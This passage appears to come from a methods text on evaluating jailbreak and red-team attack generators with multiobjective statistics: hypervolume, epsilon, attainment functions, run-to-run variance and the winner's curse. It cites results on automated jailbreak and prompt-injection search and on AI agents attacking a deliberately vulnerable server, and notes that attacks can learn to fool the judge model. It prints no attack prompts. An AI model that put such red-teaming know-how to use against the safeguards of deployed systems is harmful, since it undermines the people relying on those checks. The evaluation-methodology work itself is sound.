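*Analyzing the Landscape of the Indicator-based Subset Selection Problem* (Korogi and Tanabe, 2025) avoided this problem by ranking every possible choice of five points from about 50, roughly two million sets on each of seven fronts. It calculated the rank correlation between every pair of seven indicators on each front. All but three of the 147 correlations were positive, though their size varied widely with the front. One of the three negative correlations was between hypervolume and R2. Epsilon and IGD+ agreed closely on every front, although their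 correlation among the ten tuned sets had been only 0.33. One likely reason is that most of the two million sets are mediocre, and indicators agree more readily that a set is poor than on which of two good sets is better.

Korogi and Tanabe also found that epsilon often can't distinguish between good sets. On one front, 24 different sets tied for the best epsilon value, and two of these had completely different distributions of points. This happens because epsilon depends on a single score.

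Indicators disagree in a similar way on sets from real searches. In *A Correlation Analysis of Set Quality Indicator Values in Multiobjective Optimization* (2016), Liefooghe and Derbel compared six indicators on sets of low, medium and high quality, and no two ranked the sets identically. Hypervolume was consistent with R2, while the two versions of epsilon agreed less with the rest. In *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (2023), Tanabe and Li reviewed 14 indicators for algorithms guided by a user's preferences and found that the ranking of these algorithms depends on the indicator.

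The fronts in these studies are mostly mathematical test cases, so the correlations don't apply to red-team generators. But the studies show that the choice of indicator can decide a comparison. *A critical review* of a 2016 guide to choosing indicators argues that this choice matters even between indicators meant to measure the same quality, because the results have to match what the decision maker wants.

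### What a combination of indicators can prove

Each indicator leaves something out, which is a reason to report several. Zitzler and colleagues worked out what such a report could prove. They considered any finite list of unary indicators, together with any rule that takes the two sets' scores and returns yes or no, such as "A has the higher hypervolume" or "A leads on at least three of five indicators".

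A set of results A is better than a set B if A covers every result in B but B doesn't cover every result in A. A rule meant to detect this can be judged by two criteria. It is compatible if it returns yes only when A is better, and complete if it returns yes whenever A is better.

The hypervolume rule is complete but not compatible, since the specialists can have a higher hypervolume than the balanced configuration without being better. Other rules are compatible but not complete. For example, one could enclose each set in a cube and answer yes only if the worst corner of A's cube beats the best corner of B's. A yes would then be conclusive, but the test would miss most cases where A is better.

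Their Theorem 1 states that no rule based on a finite number of unary indicators is both compatible and complete when there are two or more objectives with real-valued scores. The proof compares the number of possible sets with the number of possible lists of scores:

1. Draw a straight line sloping downwards on a chart of two objectives. Moving along it improves one score and worsens the other, so no point on the line dominates another. Any selection of points from the line is therefore a valid approximation set.
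2. On this line, A is better than B exactly when A contains all of B's points and at least one more, because no point covers any other.
3. Suppose that some rule detects this without error. Then two different sets can never have the same scores on every indicator, for reasons given below.
4. The line has as many points as there are real numbers. A collection always has more subsets than members, even when it is infinite, so there are more sets on the line than there are real numbers.
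5. There are only as many lists of k real numbers as there are single real numbers, because interleaving the digits turns any such list into one number. There are therefore more sets than lists of scores, and some two sets must share a list. This contradicts step 3.

Step 3 is true because a rule that sees only the scores has to treat two sets with equal scores in the same way. Suppose that A and B are different sets with equal scores. There are three cases:

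- If A contains B, the rule must answer that A is better than B. It would then also answer that A is better than A, which is false.
- If neither contains the other and A has at least two points, take a point z that is in A but not in B. A is better than the set {z} and B is not, but the rule would give the same answer for both.
- If each set has only one point, add a third point from the line to A. The enlarged set is better than A but not better than B, and again the rule couldn't tell the difference.

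The same proof works for more objectives if the extra scores stay constant along the line. The theorem does not apply to an infinite number of indicators. Zitzler and colleagues conclude that no finite list of criteria fully determines what makes a good approximation set.

### Sets of limited size, and Theorem 2

The proof requires sets of unlimited size. Zitzler and colleagues show that a single indicator is enough if the number of results in each set is capped. The indicator packs all the scores into one number. For example, the two specialists' scores, 346.4, 0.436, 169.2 and 0.553, could become 3464043616920553. A rule could then unpack two such numbers and check dominance directly.

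This indicator is exact but useless as a measure of quality, because a larger number doesn't mean a better set and the difference between two numbers has no meaning. Zitzler and colleagues therefore add the requirement, which most researchers take for granted, that A covers B if and only if A scores at least as high as B on every indicator.

By Theorem 2, this requires at least as many indicators as objectives, even if every set contains only one result. With two objectives and one indicator, either the balanced configuration scores at least as high as the diversity specialist, or the reverse. Whichever scores at least as high would then count as covering the other, although neither covers the other. For more objectives, the proof shows that having fewer indicators than objectives would require uncountably many separate boxes in the space of indicator values, which has room for only countably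 many.

A configuration scored on success, coverage, diversity and realism therefore needs at least four numbers, and its four original scores are enough. Combining them into one overall score always ranks some results above others even though each beats the other on at least one of the four.

### How far the theorems apply to red teaming

Red-team results don't meet the conditions of Theorem 1. Papers round their scores, so each objective has a finite number of possible values, and a generator has a limited number of settings. In principle, a single packed number could therefore summarise any published comparison exactly.

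The counting argument still matters. If two objectives each have 1,000 possible scores, there are about 2 × 10⁶⁰⁰ possible approximation sets, and an exact rule needs a different list of indicator values for each set. 200 indicators with 1,000 possible values each give only 10⁶⁰⁰ lists, which is too few.

Small sets need far fewer indicators. There are about 2.5 × 10¹¹ sets of at most two results. Three indicators give only 10⁹ lists of values, too few to distinguish all of these sets, but four indicators are enough. Two results on two objectives also consist of four scores, so the exact summary is no shorter than the original data.

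This is a reason for red-teaming papers to publish the scores of every setting. Jailbreak-Zero's eight settings have four scores each, and those 32 numbers fit in a small table that anyone can use to check dominance. Readers can't make that check if a paper gives only each generator's hypervolume, even if it adds a few more unary indicators.

### What a higher score proves

Hypervolume is Pareto-compliant, so if every result beats the reference point and set A has a higher hypervolume than set B, then B is not better than A. The higher value does not establish that A is better, because the two sets may be incomparable.

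EvoJail won on hypervolume in 15 scenarios, so no rival's set can have dominated EvoJail's in any of them. However, its developers reported that EvoJail's set dominated every rival's in only four of those scenarios.

The exact form of R2 supports the same conclusion, and so do weakly compliant indicators such as IGD+ when the scores differ. If the scores tie, a weakly compliant indicator doesn't show whether one set is better than the other.

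Disagreement between such indicators also shows that two sets are incomparable. If A leads on hypervolume and B leads on R2, for example, neither set is better than the other. Agreement is weaker evidence, since epsilon, IGD+ and R2 all favoured the balanced configuration at first even though it is not better than the specialists.

Indicators that are not even weakly compliant can't support any of these conclusions. Zitzler and colleagues give an example for generational distance, which measures how far each result is from the nearest best possible one. Suppose lower scores are better and the best possible results are (1, 0) and (0, 10). The result (2, 5) beats (3, 9) on both objectives, but it is 5.1 from the nearest best result, while (3, 9) is only 3.2 away. The worse result therefore has the better indicator value. Measures of how widely or evenly a set's results are spread can also give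 the worse set a better value.

### Binary indicators

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to binary indicators, which look at both sets together. The two directions of epsilon are enough to identify the relation between them:

| Values of epsilon | Relation |
|---|---|
| ε(A, B) < 0 | A strictly dominates B |
| ε(A, B) ≤ 0 and ε(B, A) > 0 | A is better than B |
| Both are 0 | The sets are equal |
| Both are above 0 | The sets are incomparable |

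For example, on diversity and fidelity alone, epsilon between the balanced configuration and Jailbreak-Zero's two untrained settings from the earlier table is −0.22 in one direction and 0.60 in the other. The balanced configuration could lose 0.22 on both scores and still match or beat both untrained settings, so it strictly dominates them. Scaling affects the size of these numbers but can't change their signs as long as it preserves the order of the scores, so the verdict on dominance is reliable even when the scale is arbitrary. The comparison of 0.39 with 0.58 is less reliable because it depends on the scale.

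Hypervolume also has a binary version, which measures the area that one set covers and the other doesn't. Measured from (0, 0) on the original scores, this area is 10.6 for the balanced configuration and about 19 for the specialists. Both are positive, so the sets are incomparable. Subtracting one hypervolume from the other gives the specialists a lead of 8.4 but doesn't show the area that only the balanced configuration covers.

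Zitzler and colleagues prove that this is a general problem with indicators for which I(A, B) = −I(B, A), such as any difference between two scores. Such an indicator can detect exactly when one set is better only if it equals zero for every incomparable pair, and a difference in hypervolume is usually not zero for those pairs.

A simpler binary indicator is the share of B's results that A matches or beats. It also shows when one set is better, but not by how much. It is zero in both directions for the balanced configuration and the specialists, regardless of the size of the gaps between them.

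Binary indicators take more space to report, since t generators need t(t − 1) values instead of t. Nine generators, for example, would have nine hypervolumes but 72 epsilon values. A paper comparing only a handful of generators could still print the two epsilon values for each pair beside the hypervolumes. Readers could then see which leads in hypervolume reflect a better set and which depend on the reference point.

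## Attainment functions and variation between runs

A generator and its target both generate text partly at random, so a second run with the same settings gives different results, and the generator that did best in the first run may not do best in the second. The last two sections did not account for this variation.

### How much results change

*AMT-X* (2026) describes a red-teaming pipeline that attacks its targets over several turns of conversation. In three runs with identical settings and 42 attacks each, the pipeline fully succeeded on 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6% of attacks. Chance alone would produce a spread of about this size if every attack had a 71% probability of working. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports similar variation. Across six tests with three runs each, the standard deviation of the success rate averaged 7.1 percentage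 points and reached 11.5.

Results still vary between runs when the temperature is set to zero, so that a model always picks its most likely next word. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of AI agents on web development, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one of two temperature-zero runs and failed in the other.

A steady success rate can also hide changes in which attacks work. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) measured how often AI agents could reproduce 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. One run reproduced 56 and another reproduced 52, but 11 were reproduced only in the first run and 7 only in the second. Together the two runs reproduced 63.

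Variation between runs can be larger than the difference between two generators. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, searched for prompt injections against GPT-4o-mini with two versions of a search algorithm, running each with five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). One version averaged 4.6 alerts per run and the other 1.8, but a single run of the first version produced 16 alerts, and its other four averaged 1.75. With only that one seed, the first version would have looked far better than it usually is. Most alerts in their experiments were false alarms.

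Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target*, ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately insecure server. The server had three services to break into, and each model worked alone for up to 25 steps. The results for three of the models were:

| Attacking model | Runs that broke at least one service | At least two | All three | Different attack sequences |
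|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92 | 92 | 85 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 94 | 56 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79 | 61 | 25 | 69 |

GPT-4o-mini always broke at least one service, but Gemini broke all three much more often. Neither model dominates the other on both the rate of breaking all three and the number of different sequences, but GPT-4o-mini dominates Qwen.

The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4, broke all three services in 61 runs, but overload at its provider cut 39 others short. An early draft of the study counted the provider's error messages as refusals by the model. Claude's success rate on one service fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50, so its runs were not independent draws from the same distribution. Alternating between generators, instead of finishing one generator's runs before starting the next, would spread such disruptions more evenly.

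### The probability of reaching a goal

The first three columns of the table show how many runs reached a certain standard. Fonseca and Fleming (1996), in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, extended this idea to several objectives, and Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall (2001), in *Inferential performance assessment of stochastic optimisers and the attainment function*, gave it a formal definition. A goal z is a list of minimum scores, one for each objective. (This is different from an attack goal, which is a harmful request.) A run reaches z if at least one of its results meets every minimum. If X is the set of results from one run, the attainment function is

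α(z) = P(some result a in X has aᵢ ≥ zᵢ for every objective i).

The estimate from n runs is the share that reached the goal:

αₙ(z) = (number of runs that reached z) / n.

For a generator with several settings, one run is a pass through all of them, including any training, because training results also vary. Jailbreak-Zero's published table has only one set of scores per setting, which isn't enough to estimate an attainment function.

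### Two generators with the same average

Suppose two new generators, A and B, each run ten times and return one result per run, scored from 0 to 1 on coverage and realism. A returns (0.5, 0.5) every time. B returns (0.8, 0.5) in five runs and (0.2, 0.5) in the other five.

The average result is (0.5, 0.5) for both, although B never returned that result. Their mean hypervolume from (0, 0) is also the same. A's is always 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and B's is 0.40 in half its runs and 0.10 in the rest, which also averages 0.25. The attainment function shows the difference:

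| Goal (coverage, realism) | Runs of A that reach it | Runs of B that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 10 | 5 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0 | 5 |

A team that runs its generator once before each release and needs coverage of at least 0.4 every time should choose A. A team that needs coverage of 0.7 should choose B and expect to run it more than once. The chance that at least one of k runs reaches 0.7 is 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which is 75% for two runs and 97% for five.

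Combining the attacks from several runs could change this advice. If two of A's runs covered different halves of the categories, together they would cover all of them. An attainment function for single runs can't show this, so a team that plans to combine two runs should treat each pair as one run. The benefit of combining runs can also level off. When Bhatt and colleagues combined agents with different seeds, 20 agents found four types of attack. Using 100 agents added no new types, although the number of attacks grew to 54.

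A and B have the same mean hypervolume because of a general relationship that Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca (2011), in *The Relationship Between the Covered Fraction, Completeness and Hypervolume Indicators*, proved:

mean hypervolume = ∫ α(z) dz,

where the integral runs over all goals better than the reference point. Mean hypervolume therefore adds up the probabilities of reaching every goal and gives each goal equal weight. B is 50 points less likely than A to reach goals with coverage between 0.2 and 0.5, and 50 points more likely to reach those between 0.5 and 0.8. The two regions have the same area, so the differences cancel out. The relationship also holds if the user gives some goals more weight than others. Extra weight on goals with coverage above 0.5 would put B ahead.

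### Why rescaling doesn't matter

The attainment function depends only on whether each score a is at least its minimum z. For any increasing function g, a ≥ z exactly when g(a) ≥ g(z), so rescaling the scores and the goal in the same way never changes which runs reach the goal. If we square everything, the goal (0.7, 0.4) becomes (0.49, 0.16) and B's better result becomes (0.64, 0.25), which still reaches it.

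Mean hypervolume does change with the scale of the scores. A and B tie on the original scale, but B leads with squared scores (0.085 to 0.063) and A leads with square roots (0.50 to 0.47).

Red-team generators can therefore be compared on fidelity, relative perplexity or its logarithm, because the same runs reach the goal whichever is used. Lower values are better for the last two, so a minimum for fidelity becomes a maximum for them. The user still has to decide which goals matter.

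### Attainment surfaces and difference plots

A map can show the attainment function when there are two objectives. Fonseca and Fleming divide this map into goals that every run reached, goals that only some runs reached, and goals that no run reached. The median attainment surface is the edge of the region that at least half the runs reached. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) recommends the median surface as a summary, with other levels for a more optimistic or pessimistic view.

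In the example, A's median surface has its corner at (0.5, 0.5) and B's has its corner at (0.8, 0.5), so the median alone makes B look better. At the 75% level, which shows what a generator reaches in at least 75% of its runs, B's corner drops to (0.2, 0.5) while A's stays where it was. If B had done well in four runs instead of five, its median surface would have dropped to (0.2, 0.5) too. Plotting the 25% and 75% surfaces beside the median shows how much the results vary between runs. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) describes software that draws all three surfaces for two objectives.

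A corner of an attainment surface may be a point that no run found. If one run finds (0.8, 0.3) and another finds (0.4, 0.7), both do at least as well as (0.4, 0.3) on each objective, so the surface that both runs attain has its corner there.

A difference plot colours each goal by α for one generator minus α for the other. For A and B, it would show a strip favouring A at coverage between 0.2 and 0.5 and an equally strong strip favouring B between 0.5 and 0.8. López-Ibáñez, Stützle and Paquete provide plots of this kind in *Graphical Tools for the Analysis of Bi-objective Optimization Algorithms*. Readers with different needs can each look up the goals that matter to them.

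### Reaching two goals in the same run

An attainment surface treats each goal separately. *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) warns that fewer than half of all runs may reach the whole of a median surface. It's possible that none do.

Two generators can have identical attainment functions but differ in how often they reach two goals in the same run. In another invented example, generator C returns (0.8, 0.3) in half its runs and (0.3, 0.8) in the other half. Generator D returns both results in half its runs and only (0.3, 0.3) in the rest. Each generator reaches the goal (0.8, 0.3) half the time and (0.3, 0.8) half the time. Their attainment functions are identical, and both have a mean hypervolume of 0.24, measured from (0, 0). But C never reaches both (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) in the same run, while D does so half the time.

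Fonseca, Grunert da Fonseca and Paquete (2005), in *Exploring the Performance of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimisers with the Second-Order Attainment Function*, measure this with

α₂(y, z) = P(one run reaches both y and z).

Subtracting α(y) × α(z), the value for independent goals, gives a covariance between −0.25 and 0.25. For these two goals, C has the lowest possible covariance and D the highest. D suits a team that wants both a broad configuration and a realistic one from the same run. C suits a team that would be satisfied with either, because every run provides one of them.

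### Testing whether a difference is real

Two generators with the same attainment function would still have different estimates after ten runs each. A permutation test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain:

1. Estimate both attainment functions and find the largest gap between them at any goal.
2. Put all the runs together and deal them out at random into two groups of the original sizes.
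3. Find the largest gap between the two groups.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, for example 10,000. The p-value is the share of random deals with a gap at least as large as the real one.

The test assumes that the runs are independent, but it doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores or depend on their scale. Fonseca and Fleming had instead run a separate test at each of many points along a median surface, which makes a false positive more likely. Testing only the largest gap avoids this problem.

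For A and B, the largest gap is 0.5. Considering every way to split the 20 runs into two groups of ten gives a p-value of 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Ten runs each are not quite enough to distinguish these two generators, even though they behave very differently. With 12 runs each and the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.027.

The same test works on second-order attainment functions and can find differences that the first-order version misses. Fonseca, Grunert da Fonseca and Paquete compared two genetic algorithms with 21 runs each. The largest first-order gap was 0.571 (p = 0.091), and the largest second-order gap was 0.762 (p = 0.016). They found that one algorithm was more likely to reach certain pairs of goals in the same run. The second-order test needs far more computation. On their other example, it took 40 days on a single processor of the time.

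### How many runs are enough

The estimate at any one goal is the proportion of runs that reached it, so its uncertainty is easy to calculate. B reached (0.7, 0.4) in five of ten runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76% for its true probability. A reached (0.4, 0.4) in all ten runs, but its interval still extends down to 72%.

Erdem estimates that the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about plus or minus 18 points with 30 runs and 10 points with 100. He recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of attacker and target, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 50% against 19%. Smaller differences need closer to 100 runs. He cites a survey in which earlier studies of AI attackers typically used one to ten runs per model.

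With three runs per generator, the permutation test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. Even if the generators' results don't overlap at all, the actual division and the same division with the groups swapped both have the largest possible gap, so the p-value is at least 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs each, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

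One full Jailbreak-Zero run in one language needs 700,000 answers at its usual budget, so thirty runs would need 21 million. A smaller budget per run would make thirty runs more practical, but the results would describe the generator at that budget, not at its usual one.

### Four objectives

A map of the attainment function for success, coverage, diversity and realism would need four dimensions. With three objectives, the function can still be drawn as surfaces, though these are harder to read.

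Computing the surfaces also becomes harder with more objectives. *On the Computation of the Empirical Attainment Function* (Fonseca, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2011) shows that, for a fixed number of runs and two or three objectives, the number of corners grows at most in proportion to the number of results. With four objectives, it can grow with the square of the number of results, so two runs of 50 results each can produce a surface with 2,500 corners, compared with at most 100 for two objectives.

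Fewer runs also meet a goal when it sets minimums on more objectives. If a generator meets each of four minimums in 80% of its runs, and these events are independent, it meets all four in only 41%. When few runs meet a goal, estimating how often the generator meets it takes many runs.

A practical alternative is to choose a few goals before the experiment, each setting a minimum for every objective, such as a success rate of 50%, 12 of 14 categories, 200 topics and a fidelity of 0.45. The result for each goal is just the proportion of runs that reach it, with a confidence interval, however many objectives there are. Another option is to fix minimums for two of the objectives and plot the other two, counting only results that meet both minimums.

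### Making the budget an axis

A generator's results also depend on how long it runs. Grunert da Fonseca and colleagues suggest treating time as one more objective to minimise, so that each goal includes a deadline. For example, a goal might be to reach coverage of 0.7 and realism of 0.4 within 5,000 queries, and α is the probability of reaching both scores within that limit.

Attainment functions work even with a single measure of quality. In *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*, López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) plot quality against running time. The usual method counts how many preset targets an algorithm has reached by each moment. They show that this count only approximates the attainment function, which needs no preset targets.

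We can also ask how many queries a generator needs to reach a given goal. In *COCO*, which describes a platform for testing optimisation algorithms, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue that the number of evaluations needed to reach a target is easier to interpret than the quality reached after a fixed number of evaluations. It's clear what it means for one generator to need twice as many queries as another, but less clear what it means to reach twice the hypervolume.

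Brockhoff, Auger and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, apply this to every goal on the chart. Their average runtime attainment function estimates the expected cost of reaching each one. Runs that never reach a goal have to count, because otherwise a generator that rarely succeeds but does so quickly would look cheap. If k of n runs reach the goal at costs t₁ to tₖ, and every other run stops at a limit t_max, Fonseca and Grunert da Fonseca, in *The Attainment-Function Approach to Stochastic Multiobjective Optimiser Assessment and Comparison*, give the estimate

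expected cost = (t₁ + … + tₖ)/k + ((n − k)/k) × t_max.

The second term is the average number of queries used by failed runs before a success. Suppose every run in the example has a limit of 1,000 queries, and A needs 800 queries to reach (0.4, 0.4). B reaches that goal after 300 queries in its good runs and never in its bad ones. B's expected total is 300 + (5/5) × 1,000 = 1,300 queries, so A needs fewer queries on average even though B is faster when it succeeds. For (0.7, 0.4), if B's good runs take 600 queries, its expected total is 1,600. A has no finite estimate for that goal because none of its runs reached it.

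Which generator needs fewer queries depends on the limit for each run. If B's operator stopped each run after 300 queries and started again, the expected number of queries to reach (0.4, 0.4) would fall to 600, fewer than A needs. A fair comparison therefore lets each generator use a sensible restart rule, chosen on separate runs.

### Why the best attack looks better than it is

Many generators try a large number of attacks, score each on a few responses and keep the one with the highest score. That attack is likely to be better than average, but chance is also likely to have raised its score. The score therefore tends to overstate how well the attack works, an effect known as the winner's curse.

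Suppose a generator tries 16 attacks, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each one on 20 responses. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 points. The highest of 16 normally distributed values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring attack will appear to succeed about 70% of the time.

The overstatement is smaller when the attacks really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that, for independent errors, simplifies to

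expected overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true success rates, e is the standard error of each score, and κ depends on the number of candidates (1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16). If the true rates in the example had a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would score about 77% on average, but its true rate would average 62%. With 200 responses per attack, the overstatement would fall from 15 points to about two.

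Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best. When the models used the same 16 test questions each time to choose between versions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The tasks were classification and mathematics, but an attack generator that keeps its highest-scoring prompts selects in the same way.

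This selection happens in every cell of an archive. If the best attacks in 100 cells score 0.1 too high for quality on average, the QD-score is 10 points too high. Generators that try more attacks per cell gain more from luck, so the error can also change their ranking. Reporting the best of several runs has a similar effect. *AMT-X* takes its detailed breakdowns from the run with the highest full success rate and warns that the breakdowns are not expected values. That run's rate was 78.6%, while the average of the three runs was 71.4%.

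To correct this bias, researchers can finish the search, settle on the final attacks and then score them again on new responses from the target. If an attack is a template meant to work on many requests, the new test should also use new requests. The new score is the one to report, even if it is lower. If researchers use the new scores to choose a different attack, the bias returns and that attack needs another test.

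Hu and Tang tested the first and last versions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Rescoring this way corrects the reported figure but does not improve the choice of version. They also tried stricter rules for accepting a new version, but over whole runs these did no better than keeping any version that scored higher.

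Whether the bias matters depends on the purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes choosing the best option from estimating how good the chosen option is. An inflated score doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the strongest of 16 attacks for safety training, as long as the right attack still ranks first. But a developer who publishes the score as the target's failure rate needs to correct for the bias.

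Scoring attacks again on fresh responses removes luck but not the judge's systematic errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) argues that when a model is used to predict the results of a decision, separate data prevents the winner's curse if the predictions are unbiased, but not if the model has a consistent bias that selection can exploit. Likewise, attacks that reliably fooled the judge during the search will fool it again on fresh responses, so the second scoring needs a different judge.

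## Combining objectives and targets into one ranking

A leaderboard ranks generators in a single order, even when many of them are incomparable under dominance. To produce that order, somebody has to decide how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another. Most benchmarks average their task scores, which Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) describe in *Vote'n'Rank* as following "unspoken utilitarian principles". Other formulas rest on different value judgements.

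### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weight w on diversity,

Score = w × diversity + (1 − w) × fidelity.

The table uses the scale from the epsilon calculation, on which 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores among Jailbreak-Zero's eight settings.

| Configuration | Score | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.608 + 0.248w | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
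| Diversity specialist | 0.025 + 0.975w | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Fidelity specialist | 1 − w | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Each configuration ranks first at one of these weights. We can find where the top configuration changes by setting two scores equal. The fidelity specialist ranks first when w is below about 0.31, the balanced configuration from there to about 0.80, and the diversity specialist above that. None of the other five settings ranks first at any weight.

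A paper could report these ranges instead of a single winner. Readers who care about both objectives roughly equally would see that the balanced configuration suits them, and would still suit them if the weights changed modestly. A wider range doesn't necessarily suit more users, because users' weights may not be spread evenly.

Weights are hard to choose because their meaning depends on how each objective is scaled. With equal weights here, the full range of diversity (177.2 topics) counts as much as the full range of fidelity (0.120), so an extra 0.01 of fidelity counts as much as about 15 more topics.

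The ranges are easier to understand as the number of topics given up for each additional 0.01 of fidelity. Moving from the diversity specialist to the balanced configuration loses 25.4 topics and gains 0.070 of fidelity, or 3.6 topics for each 0.01. Moving from there to the fidelity specialist loses another 151.8 topics and gains 0.047, or 32 topics for each 0.01. The balanced configuration is therefore the best choice for anyone who would give up between 3.6 and 32 topics for another 0.01 of fidelity. These limits come from the original scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the limits.

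They assume every 0.01 of fidelity is worth the same. A team can avoid this assumption by asking its users whether they prefer 346 topics at a fidelity of 0.436 or 321 topics at 0.506.

A weighted sum also misses some reasonable results. No other setting dominates the mild fidelity setting (173.6, 0.520) on these two objectives, but at every weight either the balanced configuration or the fidelity specialist scores higher. This happens because the mild fidelity setting lies below the straight line between those two on a chart, and a weighted sum can never pick such a point. Egele and colleagues warn that combining objectives into one score often leaves parts of the front uncovered.

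### Products, minimum scores and average ranks

Multiplying diversity by fidelity gives each configuration's own hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), which is 162.4 for the balanced configuration, 151.0 for the diversity specialist and 93.6 for the fidelity specialist. Ranking by this product involves the value judgement that equal proportional changes cancel out, so doubling the number of topics makes up for halving the fidelity. Raising diversity to the power w and fidelity to the power 1 − w can weight the objectives unequally. The balanced configuration then ranks first when w is between about 0.12 and 0.66. At w = 0.7, it ranks first by weighted sum but below the diversity specialist by weighted product.

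Changing the units of the scores doesn't affect a ranking by their product, but each score needs a true zero, meaning that 0 represents none of the quantity. On the 0-to-1 scale above, the fidelity specialist's diversity is 0, so its product is also 0, even though it found 169 topics per policy.

Another approach is to set minimum scores and then choose by a single objective. Egele and colleagues give the example of a team whose current classifier has a 15% error rate and which would probably reject any replacement above 20%, whatever its other merits. Suppose a red team requires an average success rate of at least 48% and a fidelity of at least 0.50, then picks the most diverse setting that qualifies. It would pick the balanced configuration, with 321.0 topics. If it raised the minimum success rate to 50%, which the balanced configuration narrowly misses, it would pick the mild fidelity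 setting, with only 173.6 topics.

This rule assumes that nothing can make up for missing a minimum and that exceeding it has no value. That makes sense for a real requirement, such as a limit on cost, but a round number like 50% is rarely a real requirement.

Average ranks avoid scales altogether. The three configurations have the same coverage, so only the other objectives separate them:

| Configuration | Success | Diversity | Fidelity | Average rank |
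|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity specialist | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Fidelity specialist | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Balanced | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |

The balanced configuration comes last, but it ranks first under an equally weighted sum of the same three objectives, scaled as before. It scores 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the diversity specialist and 0.62 for the fidelity specialist.

The two methods disagree because average ranks count each one-place difference equally, however large the gap. The balanced configuration trails the diversity specialist by 4.1 percentage points on success, a tenth of the range across the eight settings, but leads on fidelity by more than half of that objective's range. Ranks are a cautious choice for fidelity, where the size of a gap has no clear meaning, but they discard useful information about success rates.

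### How an also-ran can change the winner

With diversity and fidelity weighted equally, the balanced configuration scores 0.73 and the diversity specialist scores 0.51. Suppose someone then submits a generator with a diversity of 169.2 and a fidelity of 1.0, and the leaderboard rescales its scores so that the new highest fidelity counts as 1.

| Generator | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
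| Diversity specialist | 0.513 | 0.503 |
| Newcomer | – | 0.500 |
| Balanced | 0.733 | 0.493 |
| Fidelity specialist | 0.500 | 0.106 |

The diversity specialist now ranks ahead of the balanced configuration, although neither has changed and the newcomer didn't win. Adding the newcomer increased the width of the fidelity range from 0.120 to 0.567. Under equal weights, 0.01 of fidelity is therefore worth about 3 topics instead of 15, which is below the 3.6 topics at which the balanced configuration takes the lead.

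If the scales are fixed before anyone sees the results, a newcomer can win but can't reorder the others. On the original scale, the newcomer would have come first with a score of 2.36, but the balanced configuration would still have beaten the diversity specialist. A minimum success rate would exclude a newcomer that only replays user messages.

Average ranks also depend on which settings are included, but they have no scale to fix. On diversity and fidelity alone, the three configurations tie with an average rank of 2. Ranking all eight published settings puts the balanced configuration first at 2.5, ahead of the diversity specialist at 4 and the fidelity specialist at 4.5. Four of the five added settings are worse than the balanced configuration on both objectives, but most of them beat each specialist on its weaker objective.

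### Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures can turn individual preferences into a single ordering of the alternatives, and the answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) puts it, is "startling". No procedure based on rankings alone can satisfy a short list of modest conditions if there are at least two voters and three alternatives. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, state the conditions for AI benchmarks. With generators as the alternatives, they are:

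- **Universal domain:** the procedure accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result ranks all the generators, with no cycles.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single voter always decides the result.

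Anything that gives a ranking of generators can serve as a voter. A target model gives one based on how often each generator's attacks succeed against it, and a harm category gives one based on how often they succeed in that category. Objectives can also be voters, as can indicators such as hypervolume and R2. If the voters are objectives, weak Pareto requires a generator that beats another on every objective to rank above it, which agrees with strict dominance.

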